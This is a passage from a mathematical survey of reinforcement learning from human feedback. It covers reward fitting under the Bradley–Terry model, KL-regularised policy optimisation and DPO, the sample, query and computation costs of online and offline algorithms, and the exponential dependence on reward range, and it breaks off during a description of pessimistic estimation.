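# The statistical, computational and query complexity of reinforcement learning from human feedback

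## How comparisons become a policy, and the three costs that theory counts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each outcome, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. But someone who can't write a formula for a good summary can usually pick the better of two summaries, and RLHF relies on that ability.

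Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form when they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people to choose between video clips one or two seconds long. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the language model GPT-3. Their human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

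### From a choice to a policy

A policy maps a situation to a distribution over actions. For a language model, it maps a prompt to a distribution over responses. Training starts from a reference policy, usually a model already trained to imitate answers written by people. The developer collects two responses to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such choices. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa is, and one model answered Jacob Zuma. The person preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

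The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores each response, so that preferred responses tend to score higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on their rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

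### The two formal settings

Most theory of RLHF for language models treats the problem as a contextual bandit. The learner receives a prompt x drawn from a fixed distribution and chooses a response y. The whole response counts as one action and does not affect which prompt comes next. It has a true reward r⋆(x, y) between 0 and R_max, which the learner never observes. Instead, a person compares two responses to the same prompt.

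Robots and games need the episodic decision process, which *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) sets out in a standard form. An episode lasts H steps. At each step the learner sees a state, picks an action and moves to a new state according to probabilities it does not know. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its reward is usually the sum of the rewards at the H steps. A person compares two trajectories. This setting is harder because the learner has to find out where its actions lead, and because a single comparison of whole trajectories does not show which step made one better than the other.

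Text generation also fits the episodic form, with one token (a word or piece of a word) per step. But each action just appends a token, so its effect is known in advance. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) therefore treats the problem as statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit.

### Fitting the reward

To learn from choices one needs an assumption about how rewards produce them. The usual one is a link function, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers one option. The Bradley–Terry model takes the logistic curve:

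P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a coin flip, a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance for the better response, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For trajectories, the summed rewards take the place of r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂). Given n comparisons, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other, maximum likelihood picks the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable. That means maximising

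Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, y_w,ᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y_l,ᵢ)).

If the reward is linear, meaning r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ for d known features φ and an unknown vector θ, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that the objective is then concave, so it can be maximized in polynomial time.

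The probabilities in the formula depend only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no probability, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. The slope of the link function also matters, because where the curve is flat, a large change in the reward difference barely changes the probability of each answer. Theorists summarise this with κ, which is one divided by the smallest slope over the possible reward differences.

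### Optimising the policy

The standard target is the KL-regularised objective. It takes the expected reward and subtracts a penalty, weighted by β > 0, for departing from the reference policy π_ref:

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

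The best policy has a closed form, an exponential tilt of the reference:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, collect the terms of the objective for one prompt. They come to β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first part does not depend on π, and the second vanishes only at π = π_β. Any other policy therefore falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from π_β.

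Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the tilted policy gives the better one a 73% probability. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in its favor. The formula is hard to use because Z(x) sums over every possible response. How hard depends largely on coverage, the probability that the reference policy already gives to good responses.

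Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids both Z(x) and the separate reward model. Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a Bradley–Terry likelihood written in the policy's own probabilities, and the developer maximises

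Σᵢ log σ(β log[π(y_w,ᵢ | xᵢ)/π_ref(y_w,ᵢ | xᵢ)] − β log[π(y_l,ᵢ | xᵢ)/π_ref(y_l,ᵢ | xᵢ)])

directly over π, without drawing new responses during training.

### Three costs that come apart

Wu and Sun want an RLHF algorithm to be efficient in three ways. Sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment, or of prompts and responses, needed to reach a given accuracy. Query complexity is the number of times the learner asks a human for a judgement. Computational complexity is measured by running time or a proxy for it. Foster and colleagues, for instance, count the responses that an algorithm draws from the language model, separately from prompts and labels.

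The first two costs already differ widely in practice. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for 50 million timesteps of play, or about one comparison per 9,000 steps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 timesteps, so people saw at most about 0.5% of the play. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this reduced the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. A day of computing cost about $25, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. If people had judged every step, labour would have cost far more than everything else. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same objection to theoretical algorithms that need an answer in every round.

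The number of labels and the amount of computation required can differ even more. Suppose a language model's reward is linear in d = 5 features and lies between 0 and 1, the target accuracy is ε = 0.1, and the penalty weight is β = 0.05. According to Foster and colleagues, XPO, a variant of DPO with an exploration bonus, needs about d²/ε² labels, which is 2,500 if we ignore constants and logarithms. Five unknown numbers determine the reward function, so a few thousand well-chosen comparisons are enough to learn it.

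Suppose that the reference model produces the only good response once in e^20 draws, or about 485 million. Even if the reward function is easy to learn, the learner still has to find that response. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that works by sampling from the model must draw a number of responses on the order of either exp(R_max/β) or the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises a response's probability over the reference model's, whichever is smaller. In this example both quantities are in the hundreds of millions. Nobody has shown that XPO's training objective can be minimised in polynomial time either.

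Even tiny problems can require a huge amount of computation. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, a deterministic policy consists of 100 binary choices, so there are 2^100 such policies, about 10^30. Wu and Sun object to several earlier algorithms for this reason. These algorithms have good statistical guarantees, but they maintain a set of candidate policies and eliminate the bad ones, and it is unclear how to do that efficiently even for problems of this size.

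### Regret, or one good policy at the end

"Accuracy" has two common meanings. The first is regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy over T rounds of learning. A round of RLHF often runs two policies to compare their trajectories, and Wu and Sun count the shortfall of both. The second ignores performance during learning and requires only a single ε-optimal policy at the end, meaning that with high probability its expected reward is within ε of the best. When the target is the KL-regularised objective, both definitions use J_β in place of plain reward.

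Regret is the natural measure when every round serves a real user, but for a laboratory that trains a model before release, the final policy matters most. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that under suitable conditions a regret guarantee converts into a guarantee for one policy. The simplest conversion picks one of the T policies at random. If total regret is at most C√T, the expected shortfall of that pick is at most C/√T, so T = C²/ε² rounds are enough to bring it down to ε. A guarantee for the final policy does not imply low regret, because an algorithm can use bad policies for a long time and still finish with a good one.

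### What the learner takes for granted

Nearly every guarantee assumes realizability, which means that the true reward or preference function lies in the class of functions that the learner searches. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that if the class contains N functions and one of them gives the true answer probabilities, then maximum likelihood on n examples has an expected error of order log N / n, measured by the squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true probabilities. Log N is about 14 for a million candidates and 21 for a billion, so a class a thousand times larger needs only about 1.5 times as much data for the same error bound. If the truth lies outside the class, the learner can still approach the best available fit, but a good fit no longer means that it has found the truth. Some papers instead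 assume that the optimal policy lies in the class of policies that the learner can represent.

That error is an average over examples like those already seen. A learner that chooses its own examples also needs to know how often a new one can be surprising. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced the eluder dimension to measure this. A new response is surprising if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier responses but differ noticeably on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence in which every response is surprising given those before it. In the formal version, which Wang and colleagues use, the squared differences between the two functions on the earlier points sum to at most ε′², while on the new point they differ by at least ε′, for some fixed ε′ no smaller than the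 chosen accuracy. For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is about d, since values in d independent directions determine all the others. For a table with a separate entry for each state and action, it is about the number of entries.

### How to read a bound

Foster and Rakhlin measure a problem's difficulty by how well the best algorithm performs in the environment that is worst for it, within a stated class. To prove an upper bound, a theorist shows that one algorithm needs at most a certain number of samples in every environment in the class. To prove a lower bound, the theorist shows that for every possible algorithm, some environment in the class requires at least a certain number. When the two bounds match up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for that class is known to that precision. Chen and colleagues caution that such sharp answers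 exist only in relatively basic settings.

O(·) and Ω(·) denote upper and lower bounds on the rate of growth, up to a constant factor. A tilde, as in Õ(·), means that logarithmic factors are also ignored. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm for finite decision processes with |S| states and |A| actions that needs Õ(H³|S||A|/ε²) episodes. Doubling the episode length H multiplies this bound by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

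"Polynomial in d and H" means that the data, computation or number of queries needed grows no faster than some fixed power of each. This rules out exponential growth, such as that of the number of possible texts, which is about 10^470 with 50,000 tokens to choose from at each of 100 steps. A polynomial bound can still be large. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized language model. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is about 1.7 billion labels, whereas Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. These figures are compatible because the bound has to cover a reward that depends on all 4,096 features in the most difficult way, and people's actual preferences are presumably simpler. A worst-case bound is therefore a poor forecast of what a given system will need, and it guarantees nothing if the system breaks one of the assumptions,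 especially realizability.

Measures of complexity have the same limitation. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that for logistic models the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the range of the scores, although the difficulty near the true model may be modest. This result, too, describes growth rather than size. The exponent in their logistic bound is divided by 4,300, so for scores between −20 and 20 the exponential factor is about 1.005.

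A lower bound applies only to the problem and objective for which it was proved. In classical reinforcement learning, regret must grow at least like √T, and finding an ε-optimal policy takes at least on the order of 1/ε² samples. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites algorithms for the KL-regularised objective J_β with regret of order log T, and others that need only about 1/ε samples when the data cover the optimal policy well enough. These rates don't contradict the classical bounds, because regret and suboptimality are measured in J_β rather than in reward alone.

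## What one comparison reveals about reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, choice probabilities translate directly into differences in reward. If a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability p, inverting the logistic curve gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(p/(1 − p)).

A 70% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, an 80% preference to a gap of 1.39, and a 99.99% preference to a gap of 9.2. A single answer is one Bernoulli draw with probability p, so the learner has to pool many answers to estimate the gap, either about the same pair or about pairs that are similar under its reward class.

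Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, but this doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, and the constant cancels against Z(x) in the formula for π_β. Wang and colleagues measure each trajectory's reward relative to that of one fixed trajectory. For linear rewards, allowing for the unknown constant raises the dimension from d to d + 1.

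The order of the responses is sometimes enough to determine the best policy. If a policy may give any response to any prompt, and there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy, it should always give the top-ranked response. With the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by exp(gap/β), so it also depends on the size of the reward gap. Gaps also matter when an action can lead to more than one outcome, because choosing the best action then requires weighing the chance of a good outcome against the risk of a bad one.

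### When comparisons cannot identify the best policy

Wang and colleagues prove two impossibility results with a decision problem small enough to check by hand. The agent has two actions. One always leads to a middling outcome, and the other leads at random to either a good outcome or a bad one. The learner is given the odds of the gamble and exactly how often people prefer each outcome to each of the others, so more data would not help.

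Suppose people always choose the better of two outcomes, and a learner must choose between a certain middling outcome and a 50:50 gamble between a good outcome and a bad one. For example, a model could give a plain, adequate answer or attempt an ambitious one that turns out excellent half the time and wrong half the time. If the rewards of the good, middling and bad outcomes are 0.5, 0 and −1, the gamble is worth −0.25 on average, and the sure outcome is better. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −0.5, the gamble is worth +0.25 on average, and the gamble is better. People would answer every comparison between outcomes the same way in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which case it is in. If it takes the gamble with probability q, it loses 0.25q on average in the first case and 0.25(1 − q) in the second, so it cannot guarantee an average loss below 0.125, however many comparisons it collects.

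Error-free rankings determine the order of the outcomes but not the trade-off between them. The link function jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero and is flat everywhere else, so κ is infinite. Asking people to choose between the sure outcome and the gamble itself would settle the question, but in this model people compare only trajectories that have actually occurred. Wang and colleagues impose that rule because people may find it hard to judge artificial examples, such as random pixels.

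The other result concerns people who do err, but in an unknown pattern. Say that they prefer good to middling 70% of the time, middling to bad 80% of the time, and good to bad 90.3% of the time. The logistic link explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different link explains them just as well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. This one starts at 50%, rises with slope 1 up to a gap of 0.3, and continues with slope 0.516. Now let the gamble yield the good outcome with probability 0.61. Under the logistic rewards it is worth about −0.024, so the agent should take the sure outcome. Under the other rewards it is worth +0.005, so the agent should gamble. (The published proof prints the two probabilities of the gamble the other way round, and with those, both sets of rewards favour the sure outcome.)

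Checking the fit would not expose the problem. Log-odds add under the Bradley–Terry model, so it predicts log-odds of 0.847 + 1.386 = 2.233, which corresponds to 90.3%. The data match this prediction, but the rival link fits them too. The loss in this example is tiny because the two curves have similar shapes. The error-free case shows how large the loss can become when the shapes differ more.

So the theory works only if people make mistakes in a known pattern, because how often someone picks the worse option is the only evidence of how much worse it is. Wang and colleagues therefore assume a known link function that gives a 50% chance of either choice when the reward gap is zero and has a slope of at least 1/κ at every possible gap. If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to people whose errors follow another curve, the fitted rewards may rank the outcomes correctly and still get the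 trade-offs wrong. Later sections cover random label flips, which distort the curve, and intransitive preferences, which no reward can fit.

### Why lopsided comparisons cost so much

Even with the right link function, some comparisons reveal very little. Repeating one comparison n times estimates its reward gap with a standard error of about 1/√(n·σ′), where σ′ is the slope of the link at that gap. For the logistic curve, the slope is σ(1 − σ), and it shrinks quickly:

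| Reward gap | Better option wins | Slope σ′ | 1/σ′ | Repeats for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

At a reward gap of 10, the worse option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Until it wins one, the learner can hardly tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 20.

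κ is the value of 1/σ′ at the largest possible gap. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, point out that it grows roughly like e^(R_max). Rescaling the rewards does not help, because the choice probabilities set the scale: dividing every reward by 10 would turn a 99.995% preference into a 73% one. A large range is also common in practice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the example of questions with a single correct answer, where nearly everyone prefers the right response to a wrong one.

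Long episodes have the same effect. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, two single steps differ by at most 1, and κ is about 5. Two whole trajectories of H steps can differ by H, which makes κ about 485 million for H = 20. A bound that looks polynomial in H can therefore grow exponentially with H through κ.

Many bounds require even more answers than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues estimate a choice probability to within about 1/√n, then multiply that error by the worst-case factor κ to get an error in reward. This requires about κ²/ε² answers, or about 50 billion for κ = 22,000 and ε = 0.1. Part of that figure comes from the proof method, which treats near-certain answers as if they varied as much as coin flips.

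The exponential enters the bounds for online RLHF, where the learner collects new comparisons during training, in a similar way. Most of these algorithms rely on optimism, which means acting on the highest reward estimate consistent with the data. The standard analysis bounds regret by the total error in the estimated rewards of the chosen responses. But comparisons control only the error in the choice probabilities. To convert this into an error in rewards, the proof divides by the sigmoid's slope, which in the worst case multiplies the regret bound by e^(R_max). The number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows with the square of that factor, so it can reach e^(2R_max)/ε². According to Chen and colleagues, every earlier bound for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model, including XPO's, grows exponentially with the reward range, and the XPO paper conjectured that this might be unavoidable.

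### Which pair to compare

Some algorithms do need a number of rounds exponential in R_max, so the exponential is not just a weakness of the proof. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a problem with three responses, whose rewards are 0, R_max − 2 and R_max. The reference policy almost always gives the worst one. In each round, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference policy. Both good responses win this comparison almost every time, so the results don't show which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, an optimistic learner of this kind stays at least 0.01 short of the optimum for a number of rounds equal to the smaller of e^(R_max)/2 and 1/p, where p is the probability that the reference policy gives each good response. With R_max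 = 10 and p = 1/20,000, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail, because comparing them may not be informative about the choice that the policy still has to make. In another of Li and Yan's examples, one response has reward 1 and two others have reward 0. An optimistic algorithm may start by comparing the two bad ones. This does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about how they compare with the good response, so the algorithm keeps favouring them. With a probability of at least 16%, it remains 0.5 or more below the optimum for e^(R_max/β)/2 rounds.

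Chen and colleagues designed SE-POPO to avoid weak opponents. It works in intervals. Within an interval, the opponent stays fixed, and a subroutine called POPO repeats the following steps for T rounds:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the opponent.
2. Ask a person which response is better, and add the answer to the data.
3. Refit the policy by maximising the DPO likelihood plus a bonus, which is α times the estimated probability that the policy's response beats the opponent's.

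At the end, POPO returns one of its T policies at random. This policy becomes the opponent in the next interval. The first opponent is the reference policy.

Earlier algorithms added a bonus for high estimated reward. POPO's bonus is a win probability, which the comparisons measure directly, so the analysis does not divide by the slope. Chen and colleagues first bound the preference regret, which is the total gap between the best policy's win rate against the fixed opponent and the learner's. Apart from a term that vanishes when β is small, the bound grows like √(dT), up to logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class, and does not depend on R_max.

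A high win rate against a weak opponent does not yet mean a high reward. If one response is 10 units better than the opponent's and another is 12 units better, their win rates differ by only 0.004 percentage points. The preference-to-reward lemma states when the conversion is safe. Let y⋆ be the best response, y the policy's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 unit better than y′, then

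r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The proof has three cases. First, suppose y⋆ beats y′ more than 80% of the time. Because y is at most 1 unit better than y′, it beats y′ at most 75% of the time, so the two win rates differ by at least 1/20. The inequality then holds because no reward gap exceeds R_max. Second, suppose y beats y′ less than 45% of the time. The win rates again differ by at least 1/20, because y⋆ always wins at least half the time. In the remaining case, the rewards of both responses lie between 0.5 units below that of y′ and 1.5 units above it. The logistic curve has a slope of at least 0.149 throughout that range, so the win rates differ by at least 0.149 times the difference in reward.

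The lemma requires a good opponent, which the intervals provide. If the opponent is 10 units below the best response, the best response beats it 99.995% of the time, and POPO finds a policy that wins almost as often. For a single prompt, a response that wins 99% of the time must be 4.6 units better than the opponent's. The proof requires only one unit of progress per interval, so after about R_max intervals the opponent is within 1 unit of the best response on nearly all prompts. The lemma then applies to nearly every response the final policy might give.

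The main theorem states that SE-POPO finds an ε-optimal policy with

Õ(d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ)/ε²)

comparisons, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is, up to rescaling, the probability of failure. The seventh power comes from adding up errors. After R_max intervals, the chance that the opponent is still too weak is of order R_max²·√(d/T), and each such case can cost R_max in reward. Bringing the product below ε takes dR_max⁶/ε² rounds per interval, and there are about R_max intervals.

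If we ignore constants, R_max⁷ falls below e^(2R_max) once R_max exceeds roughly 6.6. At R_max = 5 the polynomial is larger, 78,000 against 22,000, while at 10 it is smaller by a factor of almost 50. The theorem also assumes that the choice probabilities themselves are linear in d known features. This fits poorly with the Bradley–Terry model, in which rewards may be linear but probabilities are not. Chen and colleagues extend the result to general models by replacing d with a broader complexity measure. But Bakhtiari and colleagues show that in logistic models the related eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the range of scores, which is a reason to doubt that this measure always stays small.

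### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using another model instead of human judges. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which explores only through the randomness of its responses.

| After three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, new prompts from the training distribution | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
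| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, same judge | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled, different judge | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO leads in every comparison, but it beats plain DPO by only about one percentage point when scored by the judge used in its training. Chen and colleagues chose the weight of the exploration bonus for both XPO and SE-POPO by performance on AlpacaEval, and set it to zero in the third round. The implementation drew both responses from the current policy, so these runs tested a simplified version of the preference-based bonus and did not test the slowly improving opponent.

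A separate experiment with iterative DPO bears more directly on the choice of opponent. After three rounds, the trained model beat the original model on 91.2% of prompts when the second response came from the current policy, and on 89.4% when it came from the original model. The average reward after two rounds differed more clearly. It was −3.35 with the current policy as the opponent and −4.09 with the original model. This fits the theory that a model compared only with a weak opponent has little left to learn from once it can beat that opponent.

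### How much of the exponential remains

Li and Yan's own algorithm compares the current policy's response with the previous policy's. With A possible responses and no KL penalty, they prove regret of order (A^(3/2)·R_max^(3/2) + A²·R_max)·√T, up to logarithms. This bound has no exponential term and does not need linear choice probabilities. But it applies only to a problem without prompts, and it grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text.

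Two papers from September 2026 deal with large or infinite sets of options. Ben Yahmed and colleagues observe that the ideal comparison is between the best option and itself, where the gap is 0 and the slope is 0.25, so comparisons become more informative as both options improve. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus. The bonus is the largest disagreement about the pair's gap among reward functions that still fit the data. It is zero for two identical options, which favors comparing different ones. For linear rewards, regret is of order d√T + κd³, up to logarithms, whereas earlier bounds were of order κd√T.

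Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, reach a similar result for problems with prompts. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, compares the response that has the highest estimated reward with an optimistically chosen challenger. Their analysis counts the shortfall of both responses, even if a user would see only one. When both are close to the best, the gap in reward between them must be small and the comparison informative, but the gap can still be huge when only one is good. For linear rewards, the regret is of order d√(R_max·T) + d²R_max²κ², again up to logarithmic factors.

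In both bounds, κ no longer multiplies √T, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. This is true of how fast regret grows over very long runs. But with d = 5 and κ = 22,000, the second term of GINOP's bound is about 2.75 million, and d√T does not reach that size until T is about 300 billion. Each round adds at most R_max = 10 to the regret, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 275,000 rounds. GINOP may do much better than its guarantee, and in simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds it had lower regret than the earlier linear methods. An efficient implementation of GINOP for general reward classes is left to future work, and SI-CDB must solve a demanding optimisation problem in every round.

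Other recent guarantees contain a more prominent exponential factor. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adopts SE-POPO's preference regret and adds a bonus for comparisons unlike those already collected. The bonus requires a confidence interval for the reward gap. The interval's theoretical width is proportional to κ, but the implementation replaces it with a value estimated from past data. For the KL-regularised objective, the regret bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* contains the factor e^(2/β)/β, which is nearly 5 billion at β = 0.1. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from that bound but keeps the factor.

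### Feedback that carries the strength of a preference

All these methods try to avoid lopsided comparisons because a yes-or-no answer contains so little information about a large gap. Another option is to collect a richer answer, such as a numerical rating. A rating would resolve the error-free example above if the person's scale is proportional to reward. If the scale is unknown, the trade-off between outcomes is uncertain again, as it is with an unknown link function. Ratings can also be noisy, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues note that users of recommendation systems tend to give more accurate comparisons than ratings.

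People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times also indicate preference strength, and software can record them without asking any more questions. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), response times add the most information to choices when preferences are strong, which is when choices alone are least informative.

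In the drift–diffusion model from psychology, evidence accumulates as a random walk until it reaches one of two thresholds, and a larger reward gap makes it drift faster towards the better option. As the gap grows, the probability of choosing the better option follows the logistic curve and levels off, but the average decision time keeps falling. With thresholds at ±1 and unit noise, raising the gap from 10 to 12 shortens the average decision by a sixth. Fewer than a hundred timed answers could distinguish the two gaps, whereas it would take on the order of 100,000 answers without times.

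The 2024 paper estimates linear rewards from choices and response times by ordinary linear regression, which, unlike earlier methods, is fast enough for interactive use. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a loss function that prevents small errors in the response-time model from biasing the estimated reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on preference strength inferred from response times and cites evidence that these times often correlate with the reward gaps that models learn from choices alone.

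The calculation above covers only the decision itself. Someone comparing two long texts spends much of the time reading, and people differ in how fast they read and how often they get distracted. A learner that uses response times therefore needs a reliable model of how time depends on the reward gap, much as a learner that uses choices needs the right link function.

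## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The algorithms in the last section choose which responses people compare next. Often a developer can't do that, because the labels already exist, perhaps for responses that other models wrote, and nobody will label more. In this offline setting, the result depends on which responses the dataset contains, and more data of the same kind may not help.

Suppose a prompt has an ordinary response with reward 0 and a good response with reward 1. People compared these two 1,000 times, and the good one won 731 times, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The dataset also contains 20 unusual responses, each with reward −1, and people compared each with the ordinary response only once.

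Maximum likelihood estimates the good response's reward as 1.00, with a standard error of 0.07. An unusual response wins its single comparison with probability 27%. If it wins, its estimated reward is the highest the model allows, because a higher reward always makes a win more likely. The chance that at least one of the 20 wins is 99.8%. A greedy policy, which gives the response with the highest estimated reward, will therefore almost always give a response with reward −1, which is 2 less than the good response's. A million more comparisons between the ordinary and the good response would not change this, but nine more for each unusual response, 180 in all, would nearly solve the problem. An unusual response would then need at least eight wins out of ten to overtake the good one, and the chance that any of the 20 does so is about 1.4%.

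### Why a convergent estimate can give a bad policy

In this example, every response has its own reward parameter. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that greedy choice can also fail when responses share features and the reward is linear, even though the reward estimate converges.

Let zᵢ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the n comparisons. The data-weighted norm of a vector v is ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). Applied to the estimation error θ̂ − θ⋆, it is the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ and apart from a small regularisation term,

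‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ ≤ C · κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant. The error goes to zero, but it is an average in which each pair counts as often as it occurs.

Their counterexample has four options and the true parameter θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. The last column below gives the estimates for large n if a₂ wins that single comparison.

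| Option | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ determine the second coordinate of θ almost exactly. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ depends on the first coordinate. The worse option wins that comparison with probability 27%, and maximum likelihood then estimates the first coordinate as about 1.36, the largest value allowed by the requirement that θ have norm at most 2. The greedy policy then picks a₁ instead of a₄, for a loss of 1, so its average loss is at least 0.26 for large n. Zhu and colleagues state the bound as 0.1 for every n above 1.

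The first coordinate is wrong by 2.36, but this adds only about 2.36/√n to the data-weighted norm, or 0.024 for n = 10,000. Collecting more comparisons of only a₁ with a₂ reduces the norm but leaves the policy just as bad.

### Pessimism

Optimism can work for an online learner because if it overrates an option, it will try that option and discover the error. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that optimism is counterproductive offline, since nothing corrects the overestimate before deployment. Pessimism instead lowers each option's estimated value by a penalty that grows with uncertainty.

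Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic version of maximum likelihood has four steps:

1. Compute the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂.
2. Keep every θ whose distance from θ̂, in the data-weighted norm, is at most the error bound above. Call that bound f.
3. Score each policy by the lowest value it has under any of these θ, measured relative to a reference vector v.
4. Return the policy with the highest score.

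If φ(π) is the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, the score is

⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − f · ‖φ(π) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

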